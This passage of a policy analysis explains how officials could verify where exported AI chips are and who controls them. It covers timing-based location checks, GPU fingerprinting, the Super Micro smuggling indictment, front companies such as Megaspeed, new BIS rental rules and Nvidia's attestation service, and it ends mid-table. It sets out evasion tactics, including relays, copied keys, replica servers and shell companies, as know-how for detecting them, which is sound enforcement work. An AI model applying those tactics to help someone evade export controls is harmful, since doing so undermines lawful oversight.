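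If the landmark does the timing instead, the operator never controls the clock, and impostor servers don't help because the verifier ignores them. Abdou and colleagues require more generally that the device under test not control any of the servers that check it. The official should ask who does the timing before relying on any location result, including one from the Fleet Intelligence software that Nvidia's overseas customers install on their own machines.

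In the same article, Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of Caspia Technologies, describes a system that doesn't need distant servers. Neighboring machines keep contacting one another and detect if one of them leaves. This would help to catch an operator that removed 60 chips out of 1,000. But it shows only that the machines are together, so an operator could evade it by sending the whole cluster to Shenzhen.

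### When a key may exist outside its chip

The third condition defeats a simple relay. An operator could put a stand-in computer in Malaysia to receive the challenges, but without the chip's key the stand-in could not sign them. It would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which would take too long.

If someone had copied the key, the stand-in could answer by itself. The signature would be valid and the round-trip time short, but they would show the copy's location while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The official could not tell this from the result.

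Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider this a real weakness. The identity keys in current designs belong to Nvidia's Confidential Compute, a set of security features not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. A data-center operator has that access for years. Tee and Happel say that specialized laboratory equipment could expose the keys, but they don't claim that anyone has done this to Nvidia's AI chips. Each chip has its own key, so an operator would have to repeat the work for every chip it wanted to move.

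Chips that have left service carry the same risk. Maarten Bron, a managing director at the test-equipment company Keysight, told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted the secrets from a decommissioned chip could in theory use them to impersonate a chip. A registry should therefore keep the keys of scrapped chips on file. If a device uses one of those keys to answer a challenge, either the scrapping report was false or someone has copied the key.

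### Hardware fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical behavior, which is harder to copy than a stored number. Small variations in manufacturing make two chips of the same model behave slightly differently. *DRAWNAPART* (2022), by Laor and colleagues, used such differences to tell apart otherwise identical graphics chips through a web browser, as a way of tracking users.

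The proposed location check would work like this:

1. Before the sale, someone runs a fingerprinting program on each chip with many random inputs, called seeds, and stores the results.
2. Later, a trusted server sends the chip a seed that it has not used before.
3. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the result.
4. The server compares the result with the stored one and checks how long the reply took.

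The program makes the chip's processors race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip and forms the fingerprint. The seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so an answer for one seed won't work for another.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs. They stored eight runs from each set of ten and used the other two as tests, matching each test result to the closest stored fingerprint. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

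These results come from only 24 known chips. The matching procedure always picks one of them, even when the fingerprint comes from an unregistered chip, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well it would reject an impostor. Fingerprints from the same chip also sometimes varied widely, which would make it hard to set a cut-off for rejection. At 98.8% accuracy, single runs on 1,000 chips would produce about 12 wrong identifications, even if accuracy did not fall with the larger number of chips. Tee and Happel expect a larger population to need more fingerprints per chip.

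Timing is a harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for a signal in fiber to travel 290,000 km and back, so the server would have to know the run time very precisely and subtract it. A round trip from Singapore takes about 23 milliseconds longer to Shenzhen than to Kuala Lumpur, which is 0.8% of the run time. A natural variation of 1% in the run time, or an operator making the program 1% faster, would hide that difference. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the method is secure only if nobody can speed up the program or simulate the chip quickly enough. They also have not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable over a chip's life, through transport, restarts and temperature changes. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an operator who had defeated the known ones would still risk being caught by a new one.

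Alpay and Alpay's fingerprint measures how long each processor in a chip takes to reach different parts of its memory. The pattern barely changed on one RTX 5090 over six hours at full load. Their program also distinguished that chip from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but the two are different products, with 170 and 188 processors. A location check needs to distinguish two chips of the same model, and for that Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

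They argue that the fingerprint defeats relays because a stand-in can't reproduce the original chip's pattern, but their experiment doesn't establish this. In the B200 test, the outside servers timed replies from a network port on the host computer, while a separate program measured the chip. Cryptographic hashes joined the two results in one certificate. The hashes can reveal later changes to the evidence, but they don't prove that the port and the chip were in the same building. A colluding operator could in principle supply the fast reply from Malaysia and the fingerprint from Shenzhen.

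Fingerprints might eventually remove the danger of copied keys, but for now officials should treat them as research. Someone would also have to guard another database, because the check is only as reliable as the stored fingerprints.

### The Super Micro indictment

A 2026 criminal case involves a much simpler deception. In March, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The account below is the prosecutors', and only Sun has pleaded guilty.

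Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the sales.

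Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in total between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least about $510 million worth reached China in the few weeks from late April to mid-May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed Company-1's growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

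For the audits, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers. Photographs in the Justice Department's release show some of the replicas in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented, in connection with an audit in August 2025. According to KION's report on the indictment, Sun supplied photos and videos of the replicas while one auditor was away enjoying entertainment that Company-1 paid for.

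The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection, which is not in the Justice Department's release.

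Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. The court will sentence him on September 8, 2027, according to UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*, a Taiwanese report that draws on Reuters. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling* reported that the court had set his trial for November 2. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, writes that it has moved to March 2027, but this is a single report with no court document behind it. Chang had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to UDN, the company said in August that an independent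 review had found its current senior management unaware of the alleged scheme.

### What a location check would have added

The Justice Department mentions no location check in its account, so the case is evidence about paperwork and inspections, not about whether anyone can defeat a timing measurement. We can still work out roughly what a check would have found.

A replica without a working chip can't sign a challenge. The signing key stays in the chip, even if someone moves the serial-number sticker to another box. If Commerce had sent challenges to the chips on Company-1's invoices from a landmark near the warehouse, none of the chips in China could have given a valid reply fast enough to pass. Commerce could have found these failures without visiting, and perhaps well before December. About three months passed between the shipments of April and May 2025 and Super Micro's August audit.

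A missing reply would not have proved diversion, because genuine servers still in their boxes don't reply either. Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases, and the false leases made it plausible that the company would install them later. The check would have been much more useful if it had set a deadline for connecting the chips, or if the inspectors had picked some boxes themselves and insisted on seeing those machines run. If the results had gone only to Super Micro, the people who allegedly worked to lift the shipment holds might have tried to explain away the missing replies.

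Even a perfect location check would not have identified the customers in China or the people at Super Micro who allegedly helped them, or revealed before the servers left that the purchase orders were false. Investigators would have needed messages, payment records and witnesses to learn these things.

### Signs that should raise doubts

An examiner who visits or reviews a site will rarely find a hair dryer. The more usual signs also have innocent explanations:

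| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Replies are slow although a landmark is nearby | Congestion or an indirect route |
| Round-trip times suddenly rise or fall | A new network connection |
| Chips stop answering | Breakdown, maintenance or a power cut |
| Servers are still in boxes months after delivery | Delays in finishing the building |
| The leased space does not fit the number of servers | The firm uses several sites |
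| The operator chooses the sample, or supplies all the photos and videos | The auditor wants to save travel costs |
| Labels are loose, damaged or newly attached | Repairs or repacking |
| Sales staff press for a particular auditor or for an end to a shipment hold | A delivery deadline |

IAPS suggests investigating further when timing changes suddenly, since a change in the data center's connections could also be the cause. For site visits, Avellar and Grunewald draw on the Super Micro case to recommend that the company name its representatives in advance and that inspectors check the representatives' credentials on arrival. They also recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering.

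One ambiguous sign should change the official's estimate only modestly. In the earlier example, the files with two clean records included 6.9 diversions for every 900 honest sites, or about 0.8%. If a sign is three times as common at diverting sites as at honest ones, seeing it raises the ratio to 20.7 per 900, or about 2.2%. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to 62.1 per 900, or about 6.5%, but only if the two signs are independent. A firm that innocently moves its servers to a new hall may have unanswered challenges, changed round-trip times and unopened boxes in the same week, all because of the move. The official should ask whether the signs share a cause like this before counting them as three separate warnings.

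## Judging the owner: front companies that hold chips in permitted countries

Suppose instead that nobody at the Malaysian site has falsified anything. The firm exists, it paid for the 1,000 chips, and they are running near Kuala Lumpur at the address in the registry. The firm might still be a front for a Chinese company that could not have bought the chips itself. Inspectors looking for replica servers or forged leases would find none. Both of the official's records are true, but neither shows who benefits from the chips, which is the fact that matters most for the license.

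That may be a hidden beneficial owner, the person or firm that in the end controls a company, whatever the registered name. It may also be a customer who owns nothing and rents the chips over the internet. The ordinary smuggler's shell company makes a third pattern:

| Pattern | Ownership record | Location check |
|---|---|---|
| A shell buys the chips and re-exports them | Shell holds chips in Malaysia: true at first, then out of date | No reply, or a reply too slow to pass |
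| A shell keeps the chips in place for a hidden owner | Shell holds chips in Malaysia: true | Chips are near Kuala Lumpur: true |
| A lawful owner rents the chips to a barred user | Owner holds chips in Malaysia: true | Chips are near Kuala Lumpur: true |

A location check can expose re-export once the chips are due to be running, but it can't identify front companies that keep their chips in place. Suppose 100 of 1,000 files belong to such companies and 98% of all sites pass the check. Fronts pass as often as honest firms because both have their chips in Malaysia. The official then has 980 passes, 98 of them from fronts, so the chance that a firm that passes is a front is still 10%.

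### Shells that buy chips and send them on

A shell company is fairly easy to set up. *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (Liu), published when Nvidia's H100 was still a cutting-edge chip, describes an early case. An electric appliance company in eastern China wanted 300 servers with eight H100s each, a $120 million order that US rules barred. It went to a chip broker in Malaysia, who arranged for it to establish a Malaysian shell company that concealed any link to the Chinese parent. A registry would have correctly listed the shell as the buyer of 2,400 chips, but the shell could have either shipped them to China or run them in Malaysia.

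The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) looked for such routes in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or an average of $268,000 each.

C4ADS describes the movement of chips as consistent, but most of the value appears to come from a single day. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong importer, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million worth in one day in March 2025. That is about 65% of the $13.4 million total, if the total includes that trade, as it appears to. Some of the more valuable shipments also had no weight, insurance or freight cost on file, and their declared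 values were round numbers. These are reasons to investigate, but they don't prove smuggling. Some of the traffic from Taiwan could plausibly have been for testing, since Vietnam has chip-testing facilities.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted US-designed chips for 11.9 million renminbi, about $1.7 million, in procurement contracts from July 1, 2025, to January 15, 2026. The chips were often part of large orders with many products, and regional resellers with no license to sell Nvidia's products handled many of the sales. For instance, a state institute for communications technology bought four A100 chips from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

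The contracts are good evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, but they don't show which front companies, if any, bought them first. They are also hard for outsiders to check, because C4ADS provides the documents only on request. One of the four examples it published was a tender that nobody had yet won, and another was a facial recognition server with no chip named. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name, and says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

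A larger search supports the same conclusion. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a study for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. The purchases ran through a network of 374 organizations, including shell companies, commercial intermediaries, military units and universities.

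### Megaspeed

The largest unresolved case concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating it, but nobody has disclosed charges, and the company denies wrongdoing.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. Senator Tom Cotton called 7Road "government-owned" in a letter to the Commerce Department (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports only that 7Road has ties to state-backed investors.

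Megaspeed, a Singapore company, took its present name in March 2023. Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, became its controlling shareholder that month, according to a C4ADS review of corporate records cited in Reuters's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025* (2026). Thairath Online, citing Bloomberg's investigation, reports that she held her stake through a company in the British Virgin Islands. Since late 2023 the registered owner has been Swiftdata, another Singapore company. C4ADS could not establish who owns Swiftdata, and says only that Megaspeed's beneficial owners "may have ties" to China.

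Using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 chips, from 2023 through November 2025. More than half, at least 68,000, were from the Blackwell series, Nvidia's newest at the time. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's data centers, according to an account of Bloomberg's report on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC. The research group Epoch AI reads Bloomberg's reporting as insinuating that the Malaysian sites hold tens of thousands fewer chips than Megaspeed imported. Tom's Hardware mentions hardware still sealed in shipping crates, which might explain part of the gap.

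If Megaspeed had to put every chip into service by a certain date, a location check would narrow the question considerably. But the Chinese technology company Alibaba is also alleged to have used chips that never moved, and a location check would not have flagged those. Bloomberg reports that Megaspeed leases capacity to Alibaba at many of its sites. Nanos, Nishball and Patel call Alibaba Megaspeed's primary customer in *MegaSpeed*, a short review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, but say they could not get access to Megaspeed's cloud themselves.

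Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* summarizes the account that the Commerce and Justice Departments gave in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Bloomberg's customs data include another batch of Blackwell chips that arrived in November 2025, five months after Nvidia's decision. The chips could have come from earlier orders or another seller.

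Megaspeed told Bloomberg in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it within six months. NDTV's *Megaspeed Reacts To Illegal Ops Allegations Amid Ex-Executive's Nvidia Links* reports that the company said these inspections had "confirmed" there was no evidence of illegal transfers. Malaysia's ministry did say there was no clear evidence of violations so far, according to Crypto News Navigator. The US account is harder to reconcile with Megaspeed's claim, because the Justice Department took over after BIS's inspection. In November 2026 the company repeated that its business was lawful and said it had hired outside lawyers to investigate.

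Even if inspectors had found all 136,000 chips in their racks, they still would not have known who controls Swiftdata.

Some of Megaspeed's business partners have stopped working with it. Bain Capital's data center unit told lenders in February 2026 that another tenant, Zenlayer of Los Angeles, had taken all 68.4 megawatts of capacity meant for Megaspeed (Free Malaysia Today, *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer*, 2026). If Megaspeed had chips at that site, a registry would have needed a new address for each one.

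### Nvidia's position and the estimates against it

Nvidia has said it found no evidence of chip diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Asia Times reports that Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told reporters the company doesn't support diversion and sells only to well-known partners who work with it to comply with US export rules.

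Outside estimates suggest that many chips are diverted. The Center for a New American Security estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. AI Frontiers gives the center's figure as 100,000. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI has estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that, according to the joint statement on Megaspeed, prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

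These figures measure different things and are all uncertain, but even the low end of the 2024 estimate is 10,000 chips. Nvidia's statement could still be literally true, since it covers only what Nvidia found, and a company that sells through distributors and inspects a few customers may miss a lot.

The $4.6 billion that Megaspeed spent on hardware should not be counted in any smuggling total. The customs records cover imports into Malaysia and Indonesia, although Tom's Hardware describes the hardware as "migrating to China". Including the sum would treat an open investigation as a proven case, and would count chips that Megaspeed rented out without moving them.

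### The rules on renting and on Southeast Asia

Until November 2026, US controls mainly concerned where a chip went and where the buyer had its headquarters. The law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could generally rent controlled chips from data centers abroad. In March 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was reportedly working with a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, on a plan to use 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips, worth about $2.5 billion, in Malaysia, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026).

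BIS issued an interim rule on such rentals on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The rule is open for comment until January 19, 2027, so details may change. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, so the Malaysian firm has to apply for its 2,000 additional chips. BIS decides these applications case by case. Recipients with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports naming the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination and the number of chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out these conditions.

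The rule also covers remote use anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center gives, or will give, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, to companies that are based or have an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked sites count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. It is unclear from the law firms' summaries whether several Chinese customers count together, because Holland & Knight refers to "companies" and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to "a company".

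If the Malaysian firm's 1,000 chips are H100s, renting 700 of them to a Chinese company would fall below this limit. The exporter might still have needed a license because of a separate, older control on hardware exported "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this phrase covers a data center where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. Renting 700 of the 1,000 chips would give the Chinese company 70%.

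BIS also maintains that the older control always had this meaning, and tells companies that read it more narrowly to report their violations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Many companies had considered such rentals legal. An official reviewing an old rental therefore can't assume it was lawful just because it began before November 2026. For Megaspeed, much could depend on two things that aren't publicly known: whether Alibaba used more than half of any data center, and whether the exporter sold the chips for that purpose.

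Several provisions address changes and intermediaries:

- A data center that starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit after its chips arrive needs BIS's authorization for the new use.
- The limit also applies when a customer from a permitted country trains AI models for a Chinese company.
- Data centers that already supplied a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue, which puts the deadline at February 17, 2027. BIS has not defined "significant volume".
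- Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the exporter files the required information.

Exporters must find out who their customers are and resolve any warning signs, which BIS's "know your customer" guidance calls "red flags", before shipping. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 warning from BIS that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies could be a sign of weapons or military-intelligence use. Under the November rule, exporters must also obtain information about the data center's own checks on its customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from an embargoed country. If the data center refuses, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight.

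### The suspended rule on half-owned companies

BIS publishes an Entity List of companies and organizations that need a license for US goods that others may buy freely. A legally separate subsidiary of a listed company could once avoid these restrictions if it was not listed itself. In September 2025 BIS closed this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but BIS extended it through January 10, 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). As of December 2026 the rule remains suspended, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

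The 50% test adds up the stakes of all listed owners, so a firm is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. The test also follows chains of companies. If a listed company owns half of firm A, and A owns half of firm B, B is covered even though the listed company's economic share of B is only 25%. If the listed company owns 49% of A instead, neither firm is covered, even if the listed company appoints A's whole board. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) stresses that the test concerns ownership, not control.

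The server builder Aivres shows how large this gap is. Inspur, a Chinese technology group, has been on the Entity List since 2023. According to the New York Times' investigation, as summarized by Eastern Mirror, Inspur renamed its California business Aivres after the listing and kept the same offices and staff. The investigation found that Aivres had exported more than $3 billion worth of servers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, and alleged that they were diverted from there. Even without the suspension, the Affiliates Rule would not cover Aivres, because it excludes US companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur owned 33% of Aivres, which, if right, would also be too small a stake for the rule to apply. Aivres was also to supply the 36,000 chips that Aolani planned to buy for ByteDance's use.

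Minority stakes can still create duties for exporters. Under BIS's Red Flag 29, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but can't tell whether the share reaches 50%, must resolve the doubt, obtain a license or confirm that an exception applies. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers this duty to be in force despite the suspension (*BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026).

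### How to test an owner

An official judging the Malaysian firm can work through seven steps, starting with the public records and ending with the people who use the chips.

1. Get the firm's filings from the government register, not from the applicant. They list its founding date, former names, officers and registered shareholders, and can expose a recent change of name or owner. The trouble is that the company supplies the information. Singapore's filings have Huang leaving the post of Megaspeed's managing director in November 2023, but US investigators interviewed her as its chief executive in June 2025, and the company itself dates her departure to August 30, 2025.

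2. Follow each shareholder upward until the chain ends in named people, and work out their shares. This catches subsidiaries of Chinese or listed companies. It fails when the chain reaches a place that doesn't publish owners, when a stand-in holds the shares, or when someone controls the firm through a loan or contract instead of shares. If the chain breaks off, as it does at Swiftdata, the official should write "owner unknown" and not "no Chinese owner found".

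3. Compare the firm's age and capital with the order. Megaspeed's imports averaged about $34,000 per chip and ByteDance's planned chips about $69,000, so 2,000 chips would cost between $68 million and $139 million. A firm with $1 million in capital would need somebody else's money. An analysis from Fudan University expects US officials to ask for a business record from before October 2022, when the main chip controls began. The founding date alone is a poor guide, since a buyer can acquire an old company: Megaspeed dates from 2015 but had no revenue in 2023. Honest startups also grow fast, and some will fail this test.

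4. Ask whether the firm's business explains the purchase. An appliance maker with 2,400 H100s has some explaining to do. A front company can avoid the question by registering as a cloud provider, so the official should also look for technical staff, a working service and customers who can confirm that they use it.

5. Search for other companies with the same addresses, directors and secretaries. This can link a new applicant to one that BIS has already refused. Megaspeed and Swiftdata share an office and their only two listed officers, according to HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, but that is ordinary for a parent and its subsidiary. Firms that provide secretarial services also put many unrelated companies at one address. Careful smugglers will use separate addresses and directors anyway.

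6. Find out who paid. A hidden owner can stay off the share register, but somebody has to pay for the chips. HeadTopics reports that Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while it spent only $844,555 on investing activities. A company that buys equipment with its own cash would normally report the cost under that heading. If the figures are right, most of the increase must have come from other arrangements, such as supplier credit, leases or money from customers. All of these can be legitimate, and the official should ask who provided them. The test fails when the money has passed through enough intermediaries, or when a hidden owner presents an investment as a customer's advance payment.

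7. Identify the actual users from contracts, invoices and records of how much computing power each customer used. No other step can catch a lawful owner who rents to a barred user, and this one may also expose a hidden owner who runs its own work on the chips. It fails if the customer is itself a front or resells its access. The operator also writes the customer list, so the official would need an outside audit to rely on it.

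Searches of a firm's filings, shareholders, business lines and addresses all rely largely on what the firm has told the corporate register, and the firm also supplies its name for the chip registry. A well-chosen stand-in owner can therefore make several of these checks come back clean at once. Bank records and customers' accounts, by contrast, come from other people.

Suppose again that 10% of applicants are fronts, and that a search of the filings flags 60% of fronts and 10% of honest firms. Among 1,000 applicants, 40 fronts and 810 honest firms pass, so passing lowers the chance that a firm is a front from 10% to 4.7%. If a second search of the same filings gives the same results, the chance stays at 4.7%. Also passing a check of the firm's funding would lower it to 2.1%, if that check had the same error rates but its errors were independent of the first search's.

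The November rule lets the official ask for this evidence. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and BIS can't simply order a foreign bank to hand over its records. But the Malaysian firm now needs a license for its 2,000 new chips, so the official can ask for bank statements and customer contracts before deciding whether to grant it. The official has less leverage over the 1,000 chips the firm already has, unless the firm wants to rent enough of them to Chinese companies to need BIS's authorization.

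## Judging the chipmaker's attestation service

Bank statements and customer contracts may settle who controls the Malaysian firm, but the official has to rely on the chipmaker to find out whether a chip's signature is genuine. The chipmaker created the chip's key, checks the signature and may also run the servers that time the reply. In nearly every case so far the chipmaker is Nvidia, which has published enough about its system for an outsider to follow most of a check.

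### One check, from chip to verdict

A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular device. Nvidia's root key signs certificates for other keys, which sign the certificate for the key in each chip, so anyone who trusts the root key can follow the chain of certificates down to the chip. A measurement is a short digital summary of the chip's firmware and settings that changes if anyone alters them.

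Nvidia runs three online services for these checks. One gives the verdict, one supplies the reference measurements that genuine firmware should produce, and one reports whether Nvidia has revoked (withdrawn) a certificate. The customer installs the Fleet Intelligence agent, a small program that connects the chips to Nvidia's servers. A check then runs as follows:

1. The agent passes the chip a fresh random number.
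2. The chip measures its firmware and settings and signs the results, together with the number.
3. The agent sends the signed report to the attestation service.
4. The service fetches the reference measurements, which Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware.
5. It checks the signatures and asks whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.
6. It compares the chip's measurements with the reference measurements.
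7. It returns a signed verdict, and Fleet Intelligence shows a pass or a fail.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence runs these checks daily or on demand. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and Nvidia, describe the attestation service similarly.

The current version of Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a guide to the verdict, lists 37 entries covering the certificates, the random number, the driver and firmware versions, the measurements and the chip's identity. None gives the chip's location or owner. A pass therefore means a chip with an Nvidia-certified key, running firmware Nvidia recognizes, has just signed a report.

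Fleet Intelligence runs this check only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If the Malaysian firm's 1,000 chips are H100s, which belong to the older Hopper generation, Fleet Intelligence can list them but won't check their signatures. The attestation service does accept Hopper chips, so BIS could ask for their signed reports separately.

Most of what Fleet Intelligence shows does not come from a signed report. According to Nvidia's *Architecture* page, the agent reads the chips' condition through the driver and management software on the host computer, which the operator controls. The operator can also stop the agent or cancel its enrollment (Nvidia, *Usage* guide). *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its main objection to tracking chips with such software.

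### Where the location comes from

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence can verify a chip's location but has not published the method. Reuters reported that the software times messages between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers, according to Tom's Hardware, which noted that Nvidia had not formally confirmed this. PC Guide, also relaying Reuters, says the result is about as accurate as estimating location from an internet address. Nvidia has since confirmed the function, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the company's November 2026 announcement gave neither a start date for the new requirement nor a method for checking location in audits.

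The manuals suggest that the location could also come from the zone a user assigns to a machine. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes "compute zones", groups of machines in similar places, and tells users to assign machines to them by hand. In later versions the agent manages the zones, but the person who installs it can still enter a zone as an optional label. The release notes for *Fleet Intelligence* mention location fields for machines and zones but don't explain how the service fills them.

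A location in a Fleet Intelligence report might therefore be a timing result, a guess from an internet address or a label that the operator typed. In the last case, the operator would have written both the ownership record and the "location check". The official should ask Nvidia for the round-trip times, the landmark servers' positions and the signal speed it assumed, and should not count the reported location as a check if Nvidia can't supply them.

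Since version 1.5, customers can request an inventory report that Nvidia has digitally signed. The signature proves that the report came from Nvidia's service and that nobody changed it afterwards, but it doesn't prove that anyone measured the location. Since version 1.7, customers can have the service remove machines from the current list after they have been offline for a set time. The removed machines still appear in inventory reports, so the official should ask for a full report instead of a dashboard screenshot.

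Nvidia may also hold evidence in the form of internet addresses, which its *Introduction* to the attestation service says are collected along with each chip's unique identity. If requests for the Malaysian firm's chips suddenly came from a Chinese network, that would be a good reason to investigate. However, the address belongs to whatever computer sent the request, so an operator could route requests through Malaysia. Nvidia also says it deletes the data once it no longer needs them to provide the service, maintain security or fix faults.

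### What Nvidia supplies to both records

In the table of shared dependencies, the chipmaker took up one row. That row covers at least five things:

| What Nvidia supplies | Use in the ownership record | Use in the location check |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Identifies the entry | Links the chip that answered to its entry |
| Identity certificate | Can identify the entry permanently | Shows that a certified chip signed the reply |
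| Record of the first sale | Names the first holder | Helps the verifier decide which chips should answer, and from where |
| Verdict on the signature | Can confirm that a chip is genuine when it changes hands | Decides whether the reply counts |
| Timing servers | Can supply or confirm the address | Measure how far away the chip can be |

Some of these uses depend on how BIS would build a registry. In any design, though, somebody has to match the certificate in a chip's reply with the serial number on the invoice, and Nvidia supplies both. An innocent mistake by Nvidia can also affect both records. Version 1.3 of Fleet Intelligence fixed a bug that had made it report duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. If a registry had copied those numbers, two chips could have shared one entry, and a reply from either might have counted for both.

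The five items don't all fail together. Sales records and signing keys are probably in separate systems under different staff, so a thief who gets the keys may not be able to change the invoices. But Nvidia's management, or a government that can give it orders, has authority over all five.

### When someone steals or misuses a signing key

Nvidia signs different things with different keys, and the consequences depend on which one a thief gets:

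| What the key signs | What a thief could fake | Effect on the ownership record | Effect on the location check |
|---|---|---|---|
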